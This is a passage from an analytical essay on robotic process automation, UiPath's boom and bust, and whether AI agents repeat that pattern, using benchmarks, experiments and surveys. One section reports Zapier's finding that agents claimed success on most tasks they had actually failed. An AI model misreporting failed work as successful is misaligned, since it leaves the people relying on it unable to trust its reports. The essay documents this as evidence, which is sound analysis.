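Economists disagree about what counts as a bubble, and some doubt that anyone can identify one before it bursts. A workable definition is a rise in an asset's price far beyond what its likely profits can justify, driven by buyers who expect the rise to continue, and followed by a collapse. A fall in price alone does not show that there was a bubble, because investors can make a reasonable bet and lose.

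UiPath's flotation price of $56 a share valued the company at about $29 billion and implied a demanding revenue forecast. For investors to earn 10 percent a year for ten years, the company would have to be worth $75 billion in 2031. If it were by then a mature company worth five times its revenue, it would need revenue of $15 billion. That would require growth of 38 percent a year for a decade, ignoring any new shares the company might issue. In the first five years revenue grew by about 21 percent a year and reached roughly half the level required by that point.

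Revenue of $15 billion would be a quarter of a $60 billion market, which is not absurd for the leading vendor. It would exceed the whole market if the market was worth $11 billion. An investor who accepted UiPath's estimate could therefore defend the price, but there was good reason to doubt it given what most customers paid. UiPath had just grown by 81 percent, so 38 percent must have looked cautious, but very few companies grow that fast for ten years.

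The share price fits the definition fairly well. The rise in UiPath's valuation between mid-2020 and early 2021 came mostly from investors paying more for the same ARR, and the share price collapsed within two years. The rise was also part of a larger boom in software shares when interest rates were very low, so RPA was not the only cause. Executives who wanted robots because others had them were following the crowd in much the same way.

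Other features do not fit the pattern of a bubble. Sales did not collapse as sales of Lisp machines had, and UiPath now earns a profit and most of its customers renew. Blue Prism's software had the same limits as UiPath's, but its first public investors made a large gain because much less growth was needed to justify the price they had paid.

The losses also fell on investors rather than on the firms that bought the robots. UiPath's market value fell by about $38 billion between its peak in May 2021 and February 2026, thirteen times what all firms were expected to spend on RPA software in 2022. A firm that bought a few robots and stopped might have wasted tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many such firms had recovered their costs within a year or so.

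## AI agents take on the robots' work, 2023 to 2026

Scripted robots could not read an unfamiliar invoice or cope with a redesigned screen. From 2023, researchers and software companies tried to overcome both weaknesses with AI agents, in which a language model chooses each action. *ProAgent* (2023) proposed the name "agentic process automation" for a system in which a model builds the workflow and agents help to run it. By late 2026, agents could do much office work that no fixed script could. But in two experiments where agents and scripts did the same jobs, the scripts were faster and more accurate.

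### How an agent enters an invoice

Suppose the accounts department gives the invoice clerk's job to an agent. Instead of drawing a flowchart, someone writes instructions: open each invoice in the mailbox, enter it in the accounting system, compare the amount with the order, and leave any mismatch for the clerk. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a picture of the screen, or reads the code behind a web page.
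2. It sends this to the language model, along with the instructions and a record of its latest actions.
3. The model picks one action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing the invoice number.
4. The agent carries out the action and looks at the screen again, so the model can take the result into account.

The loop ends when the model reports that the job is done. In an example from *PreAct* (Li, 2026), adding one name and number to a phone's contacts takes about six rounds. An invoice would probably take several times as many, because it has more fields, an order to look up and an email to file.

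An agent needs no selector, because the model looks for the right box each time. This prevents many of the scripted robot's failures, but the user has to pay to run the model on every invoice, and the agent may give different answers for the same invoice.

| Event | Scripted robot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A button moves or gets a new name | May stop until someone repairs it | Usually finds the button |
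| A pop-up appears | Stops unless the builder foresaw it | Usually closes it, but may choose the wrong option |
| A supplier uses a new invoice layout | Stops, or reads the wrong cell | Usually reads it, but may enter a plausible wrong figure |
| The password expires | Stops | Stops |
| The firm lowers its approval limit | Applies the old limit until someone edits the rules | Applies the old limit until someone edits the instructions |
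| The same job comes up again | Repeats the same steps at almost no cost | May take different steps, and pays for each one |

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing an n-step job is p to the power n.

The system that Wornow and colleagues built with the language model GPT-4 in 2024 illustrates this. They tested it on 30 web tasks, averaging 8.7 steps, that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed. When the researchers gave the model a written procedure, it suggested the right next action 92 percent of the time, so the formula predicts that it would complete 0.92^8.7, or 48 percent, of the tasks. The system completed 40 percent, mainly because the model sometimes chose the right action but could not find the right item on the page. Without the procedure, the model's accuracy per step was nine points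 lower, at 83 percent, and the system completed less than half as many tasks. It finished 17 percent, close to the 20 percent that the formula predicts.

The formula underestimates the reliability of agents that detect a wrong click and go back. It also describes scripted robots poorly, because their errors are not random. Once a script has worked, each step will very probably keep working until somebody changes a screen, after which the affected step will fail every time.

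### Results on short and long tasks in 2026

Agents have improved greatly since Wornow and colleagues' experiment. OSWorld-Verified is a standard set of desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes each. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the model Claude Fable 5 completed 86 percent of them, and the best agent system completed 90 percent.

Real clerical jobs are often longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and took one leading model an average of 318 actions. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old company website. It has to follow a written guide, find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the purchase through email and bank records. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency in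 the records.

In June 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of these tasks, although the same model had scored 83.5 percent on the short ones. Its score rose to 54.8 percent with partial credit for the checkpoints it passed in each task. The agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Few failures came from clicking in the wrong place. The agents spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and correcting their own mistakes. An accounts department would worry more about failures like these than about a missed button, and better vision would do little to fix them.

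Scores rose quickly in the following months. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as completing 32 percent of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7 percent, but Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Agents also became faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and earned a partial score of 72.6 percent, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and earned 65.7 percent.

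Epoch AI charts only the tasks that agents complete in full, which is the more useful measure for most office work. An expense claim that passes three-quarters of its checkpoints may still result in the wrong payment. An agent made by Simular, one of the benchmark's co-authors, costs $15.70 per task and completes 28 percent of them, or about $56 per completed task. A person who costs $40 an hour, roughly the onshore wage in HfS's 2012 comparison, would do the median task for $64. The agent is therefore only slightly cheaper, before including the cost of checking which tasks it completed.

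### Office work through APIs

*AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from the automation software company Zapier, covers work closer to the invoice clerk's. Each agent gets a small simulated company with email, spreadsheets and customer records. The agent works through APIs instead of the screen and cannot ask questions. In one task, it must record a sale and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly identical names, the spreadsheet contains an outdated exchange rate, and the rule for choosing the team is in an old email. The agent passes only if every record and message is correct.

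Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* reproduces Zapier's results for 21 April 2026, when the best score on finance tasks was 8.3 percent. By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had reached 65 percent. Personnel work was harder, and the best score was 43 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If progress continued at a similar rate, agents would soon complete most of the finance tasks, so conclusions about what they can't do will probably soon be outdated.

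A failure is much more expensive when the agent reports it as a success. In one analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that agents reported success on 72 to 91 percent of the tasks they failed. If an agent completes 65 of 100 tasks and reports success on 80 percent of the 35 it fails, 28 of its 93 reported successes, or 30 percent, will be false. An accounts department using that agent would have to check every invoice before paying suppliers. Newer models may report failures more accurately, which would let the department check fewer invoices.

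### A script and an agent on the same medical website

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a real job. A breast specialist in Brazil needed mammogram and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which had no link to the platform that held the patients' other records. The doctor had been searching for each patient and downloading the reports by hand.

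The researchers wrote a script with Playwright, a programming library that controls a web browser, and built an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google. Both had to find the right patient, choose the reports from 2024 and 2025, and ignore similarly named letters about surgery. Each program processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. Each round had 71 reports to collect, so the table, which combines the rounds, has a total of 142.

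| Measure | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports collected, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Wrong or duplicate files collected | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy, counting files correctly ignored | 98.9 percent | 96.5 percent |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

All five of the script's mistakes came from one fault, which sometimes made it save the wrong part of the page or save the right part before it had loaded. The researchers found the fault in the logs and corrected it, and it did not return. The agent missed five reports in the first round but none in the second, with the same patients and instructions, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Errors like these are harder to repair than a script's, because a firm can't easily tell what to fix when the agent gets the same job right a week later.

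The paper also says that both programs collected every expected report for every registered patient, which is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed in the first round.

The agent was much slower and more expensive than the script in relative terms, but the differences were small in practice. Each round took the agent about four hours and the script 18 minutes, but the agent could run overnight. It cost about $22 more over the whole experiment. At $40 an hour, 35 extra minutes of a developer's time to write the script would have cancelled out the script's savings. Schulz and colleagues did not publish how long either program took to build, so their results do not show which was cheaper overall.

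The experiment is also weak evidence about agents in general, because it used one website and one small model when much stronger models were available. The website's layout never changed, so the experiment did not test the agent's main advantage, which is coping with such changes, and the script never needed the kind of repair that made RPA expensive. In one respect the comparison favoured the agent, because the researchers used ordinary code for the most delicate steps: filtering the reports, downloading them and removing duplicates. An agent that had to do all this itself might have made more mistakes.

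### A form that changes every time

An earlier experiment did include a changing screen. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) tested a UiPath robot and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on three practice tasks from a website for RPA developers.

| Task | Robot: successful runs | Agent: successful runs | Time to build the robot | Time to instruct the agent |
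|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a spreadsheet into a form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 40 minutes | – |
| Watch a share price and report a fall | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Read four invoices in two layouts | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 240 minutes | 15 minutes |

In the first task, the fields move to new positions in every round. The agent found the right ones each time, but its software froze partway through, and the researchers gave up after one run. The robot handled the moving fields perfectly because its builder knew about them in advance and could choose selectors that did not depend on position. The task is therefore a poor test of what happens in firms, where other people change screens without warning. Neither of these two experiments tried an agent on unannounced changes like those that broke the scripts in Zhang and colleagues' study. The long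 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* don't test this either, because its designers built their own copies of websites, partly to stop the layouts from changing.

The invoice task took the robot 20 seconds and the agent more than three minutes. The agent sometimes opened a spreadsheet program it did not need, and those runs usually failed. With only ten runs each, the difference in reliability could be due to chance, though it is in the same direction as the one Schulz and colleagues found.

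The robot's builder needed four hours for this task, including an hour learning to use the text-recognition tools and another fixing a formatting error. The agent was ready in 15 minutes but cost 28 cents per run, or 7 cents per invoice. At $40 an hour, the extra 225 minutes spent building the robot cost $150, which would pay for the agent to read about 2,100 invoices. An experienced developer who avoided both delays would reduce the break-even point to 1,000 invoices. A department that receives 1,000 invoices a month would soon save money with the robot, even if the agent made no mistakes, while one that receives 20 a month might never recover the cost of building it.

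This could matter for the many small jobs that vendors had hoped to automate. A job that takes 15 minutes to describe could be worth giving to an agent even if it saves only an hour a week, far below O2's minimum of three full-time jobs, if checking the results takes much less than an hour.

### Agents that write scripts

Because scripts are cheap to run and agents are cheap to set up, developers have looked for ways to combine them. One way is to have an agent do a job once and save its steps as a script.

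After the agent first succeeds at a task, Li's system, PreAct, turns that run into a small program, replacing particular values, such as a name, with blanks that can take any value. Before each step, the program checks that the screen looks as expected, for example that the contact form is open. If it does, the program carries out the step without calling the language model; otherwise, it hands the task back to the agent, which finishes it and writes a new program. On tasks that PreAct had already learned, it ran 8.5 to 13 times as fast as the agent.

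A saved program can reach its last step and still fail. In Li's example, a program for adding a phone contact presses "Save" although the name was never entered, so no contact is created. If PreAct kept this program, it would repeat the mistake every time it ran it. PreAct therefore reruns each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if a separate check confirms the result. Without this check, PreAct's performance got worse with use because faulty programs accumulated. Li used the scoring software that comes with each benchmark for this check. An accounts department would have to write its own, which might search the accounting system for the new invoice and compare it with the original.

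Agents usually identify a button by a number or by its position on the screen, which works for a single click but not in a script that must survive a change of layout. *AutoRPA* (2026) instead translates each action into code that searches for the button by its text and type, so the agent in effect writes a good selector.

Agents can also repair scripts that people wrote. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a language model got most of the broken scripts past the step where they had failed. If such repairs are reliable, they reduce the high cost of maintaining large numbers of robots. Somebody still has to confirm that a repaired script enters the right data, because a script that clicks the wrong box can also get past the failed step.

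### Agents that use robots and robots that use agents

A firm can also divide a single job between an agent and a script. If an invoice had an unfamiliar layout, an agent could read it and pass the supplier, date and amount to a robot, which would type them into the accounting system. Because the robot follows fixed steps, a misreading by the agent could produce a wrong amount but could not make the robot delete a supplier or click "Pay now". Schulz and colleagues' agent similarly left the downloading to ordinary code.

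In the reverse arrangement, a fixed workflow controls the process and calls an agent for particular steps. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established RPA and workflow products now offer this. A developer adds an agent to the flowchart as a block, for example to summarise an incoming email, draft a reply or send a message to the right employee. The surrounding steps remain as predictable as before, so this is a modest change for a firm that already has robots.

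Agents that use APIs, like those in Zapier's tests, save the cost of interpreting screenshots, but they cannot reach a program that has no API. Where an API exists but nobody has had time to connect it, a coding agent may be able to write the connection. If it can do that in an afternoon, an office manager has less reason to build a robot to get around the IT department. Coding agents could do more damage to RPA than agents that click buttons.

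### What the RPA vendors now sell

UiPath has adopted most of these designs. In June 2026 it launched Maestro Case. *UiPath launches Maestro Case for complex workflows* (Tarre, 2026) describes it as software for coordinating agents, robots, staff and applications on long jobs with many exceptions, such as investigations. UiPath is thus trying to sell software for work that its scripted robots had left to people.

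In the same month, UiPath opened its platform to coding agents from other companies. According to 蕃新聞's *UiPath成為首個原生整合Coding Agent的業務編排與自動化平台 全面解鎖大規模企業轉型* (2026), a UiPath press release in Chinese, customers can use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to build, test and install automations by describing what they want. UiPath supplies the password storage, access rules and audit records. Blue Prism was already selling password storage and auditing with its robots in 2012, so this part of the business has changed less than the way it is marketed.

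In September, UiPath introduced Cartographer. *'LLMs don't learn': Dines launches UiPath Cartographer* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a live map of how a company's work actually runs. Dines, UiPath's chief executive, argues that companies need one because a language model cannot learn on the job as a new employee does. Every customer gets the same model until its maker releases the next one. RPA builders faced a similar difficulty, since they had to extract rules that existed only in clerks' heads.

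Of the other two large vendors, SS&C has added agents to Blue Prism, and Automation Anywhere now sells agents too.

### Whether agents replace RPA or depend on it

In *Daniel Dines on AI agents, tokenless automation and having no plan B*, an interview with Dina (2026), Dines argues that the best automation is "tokenless". Companies pay for language models by the token, a small unit of text. Dines thinks AI should write the software and fix it when it breaks, but ordinary software should do whatever it can, because it is faster, cheaper and more reliable. Dines compares scripted software to trains, which can go only where there are rails but carry far more than cars.

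Dines has an interest in this conclusion, but the experiments support the technical part of it. Scripts were faster and more accurate in both comparisons, and PreAct became much faster by turning an agent's work into scripts. Falling prices may eventually make the cost difference unimportant, but a bank that must show a regulator exactly how it handled each payment will probably still prefer fixed steps where it can use them.

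The case against RPA starts with the work it could never do. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) argues that agents have made RPA's distinction between automatable and non-automatable tasks obsolete. An agent can attempt almost any task on a computer, with varying success, so a firm has to decide how much supervision each task needs. If most of the remaining savings are in tasks with free text, odd layouts and exceptions, firms will spend new money on agents, and scripts will become a minor component.

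Scripts could also survive without RPA vendors. Schulz and colleagues wrote their scripts with a free library, and a coding agent could have written much of the code. PreAct stores and runs its programs without an RPA product. In Forrester's *Will RPA platforms remain relevant*, an analyst disagreed with the many clients who doubted that RPA vendors could stay relevant. The analyst expected firms to use language models first for small back-office tasks, which the vendors already knew well, and predicted that models would begin choosing which robots to run as early as 2025. Products such as Maestro Case now coordinate agents and robots in a similar way.

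The vendors' best argument is therefore that a firm with hundreds of scripts and agents has to know which ones are running, whose permissions they use and who approved the latest change. The bank with 2,000 unrecorded robots failed to do this, and firms would lose track even more easily of automations that any employee can create by describing them. UiPath already has the tools and customers to provide these controls, as do Microsoft and other large software companies. The makers of the language models could also build similar controls into their own products.

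## Whether the AI boom repeats the pattern

Companies are now buying AI agents for work they once hoped software robots would do, and investors have bet far more on AI than they did on RPA. Some observers expect the same disappointment with AI, on the weakly supported belief that new technologies usually go through such a period. A useful comparison with RPA therefore depends on why robots saved less than forecast and whether the same causes apply to AI.

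### Tests of the hype cycle

In Gartner's hype cycle, a technology passes a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovers to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time".

Gerard, who criticizes blockchain promoters for using the curve to excuse failure, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful to an IT department. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted his graph in 1995 but left out his separate line for usefulness. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies would fail, but on Gartner's curve every technology appears to recover. By 2018, Gartner acknowledged that some would become "obsolete before plateau".

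For two decades, hardly anyone seems to have checked Gartner's hype cycle against what happened to the technologies on it. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts and concluded that the typical technology does not follow the cycle. The first chart, from 1995, included "emergent computing", since forgotten, and speech recognition, which took decades longer to mature than people expected.

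The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. Perhaps a fifth of technologies went from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half fell into the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4), and the rest either spread without a slump or never attracted much excitement. Cloud computing, for example, grew in a fairly straight line, while 3D printers for the home slumped and never recovered.

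These tests depend on the judgement of Gartner's analysts, who place each technology on the curve. A technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, or Gartner may have renamed it or lost interest. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of a technology's life instead.

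RPA does not fit the hype cycle neatly, because the cycle plots expectations as a single curve, while those of analysts, investors and buyers moved differently. Gartner placed RPA at the peak in 2018 and HFS declared it dead in 2019, but investors' expectations peaked in 2021 and software sales never fell.

A trough is also hard to recognise while it is happening. In 2024 The Economist pointed out that only 5.1 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4 percent earlier that year. By December 2026, a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune. The two figures may not cover the same uses, but the 2024 dip was probably temporary.

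### Perez's account of useful bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez offers a more hopeful theory of booms and crashes. According to Michael Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, her 2002 book divides economic history since the Industrial Revolution into five surges of 50 to 60 years, each built on a group of related inventions. Each surge has two halves (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). In the "installation period", investors pour money into new firms and infrastructure until a bubble forms and bursts. In the "deployment period" that follows, the technology becomes normal and other industries reorganise around it.

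On this account, a bubble is useful because investors pay for more infrastructure than customers yet need. British railway companies used money raised during the mania of the 1840s to build a national network. Telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre in the 1990s, and Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* says that all of it was in use by 2010.

The RPA boom left much less behind than the railway boom did. In the year to January 2020, UiPath spent more on sales and marketing than its total revenue, and that spending built no infrastructure comparable to a railway. Some firms kept trained staff and written descriptions of their processes.

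AI companies are building a great deal of infrastructure, but much of it will not last as long as railway track or fibre. If demand took nine years to catch up with supply, as it did with fibre, most of the chips would be obsolete by then. The buildings, power connections and methods for training models would still be useful.

Perez's theory is hard to use as a forecast because she chose her five surges with hindsight, as the ones that transformed the economy, which excludes booms in technologies that came to nothing. Analysts also disagree about whether AI begins a sixth surge or belongs to the fifth, which began with computers in the 1970s. A commentator quoted on Perez's *In the press* page warns that if a technology never becomes good enough, the bursting of its bubble is "an endpoint" instead of a turning point.

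Mullany blamed this kind of mistake on memory. People remember the technologies that succeeded because they still use them, and they unconsciously remember their own predictions as better than they were. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by comparing AI only with disappointments such as RPA, expert systems and General Motors' robots. Comparing it with electricity and cloud computing would lead them to expect a success. AI resembles cloud computing at least as closely as it resembles RPA, since firms rent both AI and cloud computing from a few large suppliers.

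### AI and RPA on the same measures

The consultancy McKinsey surveys managers about AI every year, much as Deloitte surveyed them about robots. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports the answers 1,719 people gave in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The table compares some of their other answers with the evidence on RPA. The questions differed, so small differences mean little.

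| Measure | RPA | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits that users report | 81 percent of adopters said costs had fallen (Deloitte, 2018) | 80 percent of respondents say it has made them more productive |
| Use at scale | 13 percent of organisations had more than 50 automations (Deloitte, 2022) | 44 percent of organisations that use AI say they are scaling it across the enterprise |
| Effect on the whole firm | A possible gain of 0.15 percent of revenue for a large company (Deloitte's estimate) | 37 percent report some effect on operating profit |
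| Jobs | Adopters mostly moved staff to other work, while some outsourcing providers lost work | 14 percent report a smaller workforce because of AI |

The 37 percent is close to the 39 percent reported in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), and the two-point difference could easily be chance. The share of "high performers", organisations that credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and call its effect significant, stayed at about 6 percent. Over the same year, the share of organisations scaling AI rose from 38 to 44 percent.

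Savings inside departments were common but usually small. They were most common in supply chain management. Among respondents whose organisations used AI there, 41 percent reported lower costs, and about two-thirds of those put the reduction at 10 percent or less.

These surveys have some of the same weaknesses as the ones on RPA. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, and its respondents judge their own firms. Deloitte is running surveys again too, and its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers more than 3,200 leaders directly involved in their companies' AI projects. Such people have good reason to report success, so the modest profit figure is more convincing than the productivity one.

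Research on programmers shows a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found coding activity up by as much as 180 percent with AI, but software releases up by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law, used earlier for the invoice robot, offers a rough explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have been about 36 percent of the work of a release, with reviewing, testing and deciding what to build making up the rest. This estimate is crude because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding.

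In June 2025 Gartner forecast that firms would cancel more than 40 percent of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. It also criticised vendors for relabelling older products, including RPA, as agents. The deadline is still a year away. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent. This growth is compatible with Gartner's forecast, since a firm can cancel some projects while expanding others. A cancellation rate of 40 percent would not be unusual either, given that EY saw as many as 30 to 50 percent of first RPA projects fail.

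AI shares have also fallen, though far less than UiPath's, which lost 71 percent in 2022 alone. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the declines partly to worries about financing and returns on AI spending.

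### The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail

The best-known figure on companies' returns from AI is much weaker than McKinsey's. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) of NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, wrote that 95 percent of organisations were "getting zero return" on generative AI. Journalists turned this into a claim that 95 percent of pilots fail. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), traders took the paper as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold shares, although its findings were narrower.

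The 95 percent comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80 percent | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent |

The 95 percent figure covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 80 percent that never piloted a custom tool. Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a quarter of the organisations that did pilot one succeeded (5 ÷ 20). The chart implies that four in five pilots of general-purpose tools led to implementation.

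The sample is also very small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 leaders at conferences and reviewed some 300 public announcements. The chart appears to use only the interviews. If so, about ten organisations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

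The researchers also did not define success consistently. A note to the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets. According to the appendix, the researchers assessed returns six months after the pilot, which they acknowledge may be too soon for complicated systems. But Wiblin overcorrects in saying that a quarter of custom tools "rapidly turn a profit", because a favourable remark about productivity was enough to meet the chart's definition.

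Challapally and colleagues concluded that most tools fail because they do not learn from use. They recommended agent systems that do, including NANDA's own technology. According to Wiblin, all four work on such systems. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who asked NANDA to publish its data or retract the paper.

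The paper's reported sample grew as the story spread, much as EY's impression of failed RPA projects had come to be treated as a research finding. Wiblin reports that the Fortune article that made the paper famous said it was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Jeffrey Funk had argued in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that online news and the professional incentives of people who promote innovation lead to exaggerated hopes, but here online news spread an exaggerated claim of failure just as easily.

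Ten weeks later, a Wharton study produced the opposite headline. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares the August report that 95 percent of pilots were failing with the October report that 75 percent of enterprises already had a positive return. The figures conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Wharton's 75 percent are enterprises where AI spending has paid off at all, McKinsey's 39 percent are companies where it has affected company-wide profit, and NANDA's 5 percent are firms where one kind of tool has had a marked effect, out of a total that includes firms that never tried it. A company could belong to the 75 percent and to neither of the other groups.

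Some companies in the NANDA interviews saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, without cutting many of their own staff. These are anecdotes, but they match what happened at O2, where the Indian provider lost the work. A firm can cancel a contract more easily than it can shrink its payroll when automation saves each clerk an hour a day.

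### Where AI differs from RPA

AI agents improve within months, whereas a software robot in 2020 found its buttons in much the same way as one in 2012. The best score on Zapier's finance tasks rose from 8 to 65 percent between April and late 2026. Surveys of AI therefore go out of date much faster than surveys of robotic process automation did. Deloitte's respondents in 2019 were using much the same technology as those in 2017, but Challapally and colleagues finished their research in June 2025, before any of the agents in Zapier's tests existed.

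AI can also complete whole projects, while an RPA robot took over only some of the steps in a job. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising the model Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If that team had been eight people costing $200,000 a year each, 18 months of work would have cost $2.4 million, twenty times the AI bill. Including the pay of the people who did the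 rewrite would narrow the gap, but the saving would still be far larger than the 30 percent typical of RPA.

Both companies had a reason to publicise the results, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot. Rewriting a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do and automatic tests can compare the two.

Robots were even less able to do research mathematics, because nobody could have written down the steps. According to Live Science, in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer could check this result too.

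An accounts department has no such check for much of its work. Software can compare an invoice with an order, but it cannot count the parts in a crate. AI's progress in programming and mathematics may therefore be a weaker guide to how well it will handle invoices than it appears. That progress does show that AI, unlike RPA, can do more than repeat procedures that people have already worked out.

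The sums are also far larger. Challapally and colleagues estimated that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in generative AI by mid-2025, at least ten times Gartner's estimate of $2.9 billion for RPA software in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported well over $300 billion in capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres for AI.

Spending on this scale pays for better models, which RPA vendors could not buy with their marketing budgets. It also raises the revenue that investors need, so AI could be far more useful than RPA and still disappoint them. Equipment that costs $300 billion, lasts five years and must earn 10 percent a year has to bring in about $79 billion a year after running costs. If the companies spent that much every year for five years, they would need nearly $400 billion a year. Buildings last longer than five years, which lowers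 the figure, while rising capital spending increases it.

### Which causes of the shortfall remain

AI reduces the problems that RPA had because it relied on scripts. An AI agent can read free text and unfamiliar layouts, handle many unforeseen exceptions, and usually keep working when a screen changes.

Supervision may not get much cheaper, since the agents that Zapier analysed often reported success on tasks they had failed. AI also has running costs that scripts mostly don't have. Tinkoff and colleagues found that one organisation in five was limiting its use of AI because of operating costs. The price of each token has fallen, but firms' use of tokens has risen faster.

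Eighty percent of people feel more productive with AI, but only 37 percent of firms see any profit from it. This looks much like the earlier gap between hours saved and salaries saved. A vice-president of procurement at a large drug company told NANDA's interviewers it was hard to justify a tool that "won't directly move revenue or decrease measurable costs", even if it helped the team work faster.

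Managers are again overestimating job losses. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14 percent said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed a similar gap, so a change in the sample does not explain it. Now 39 percent expect a reduction in the coming year.

McKinsey advises firms to redesign the work, as Hammer did in 1990. Nearly three-quarters of its high performers say they have fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. There were only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned their work. About 16 percent of the firms that redesigned were therefore high performers (68 ÷ 425), compared with about 2 percent of those that did not. Redesign may well help, or firms that were already doing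 well may have had more time and money for it. Either way, about five in six firms that redesigned their work have not yet had a large gain, which was also a common result of reengineering in the 1990s.

AI might make reorganisation less necessary in some jobs. If an agent can handle a clerk's work, including most exceptions, a firm with one clerk in each of twenty offices no longer has to combine the remaining work into fewer jobs. AI can also cut non-staff costs. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. Such savings show up in the accounts immediately, at the expense of companies like UiPath.

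### How to tell whether AI is following RPA

The best evidence for the analogy with RPA is that the share of firms reporting a gain in profit stayed flat between McKinsey's two surveys, even though AI improved enormously and more firms were using it widely. If the technology's limits were the main obstacle, that share should have risen. It looks more likely that firms are again adding a tool to work they have not reorganised. The same vendors and consultancies are selling it, and many executives are again buying because others have bought.

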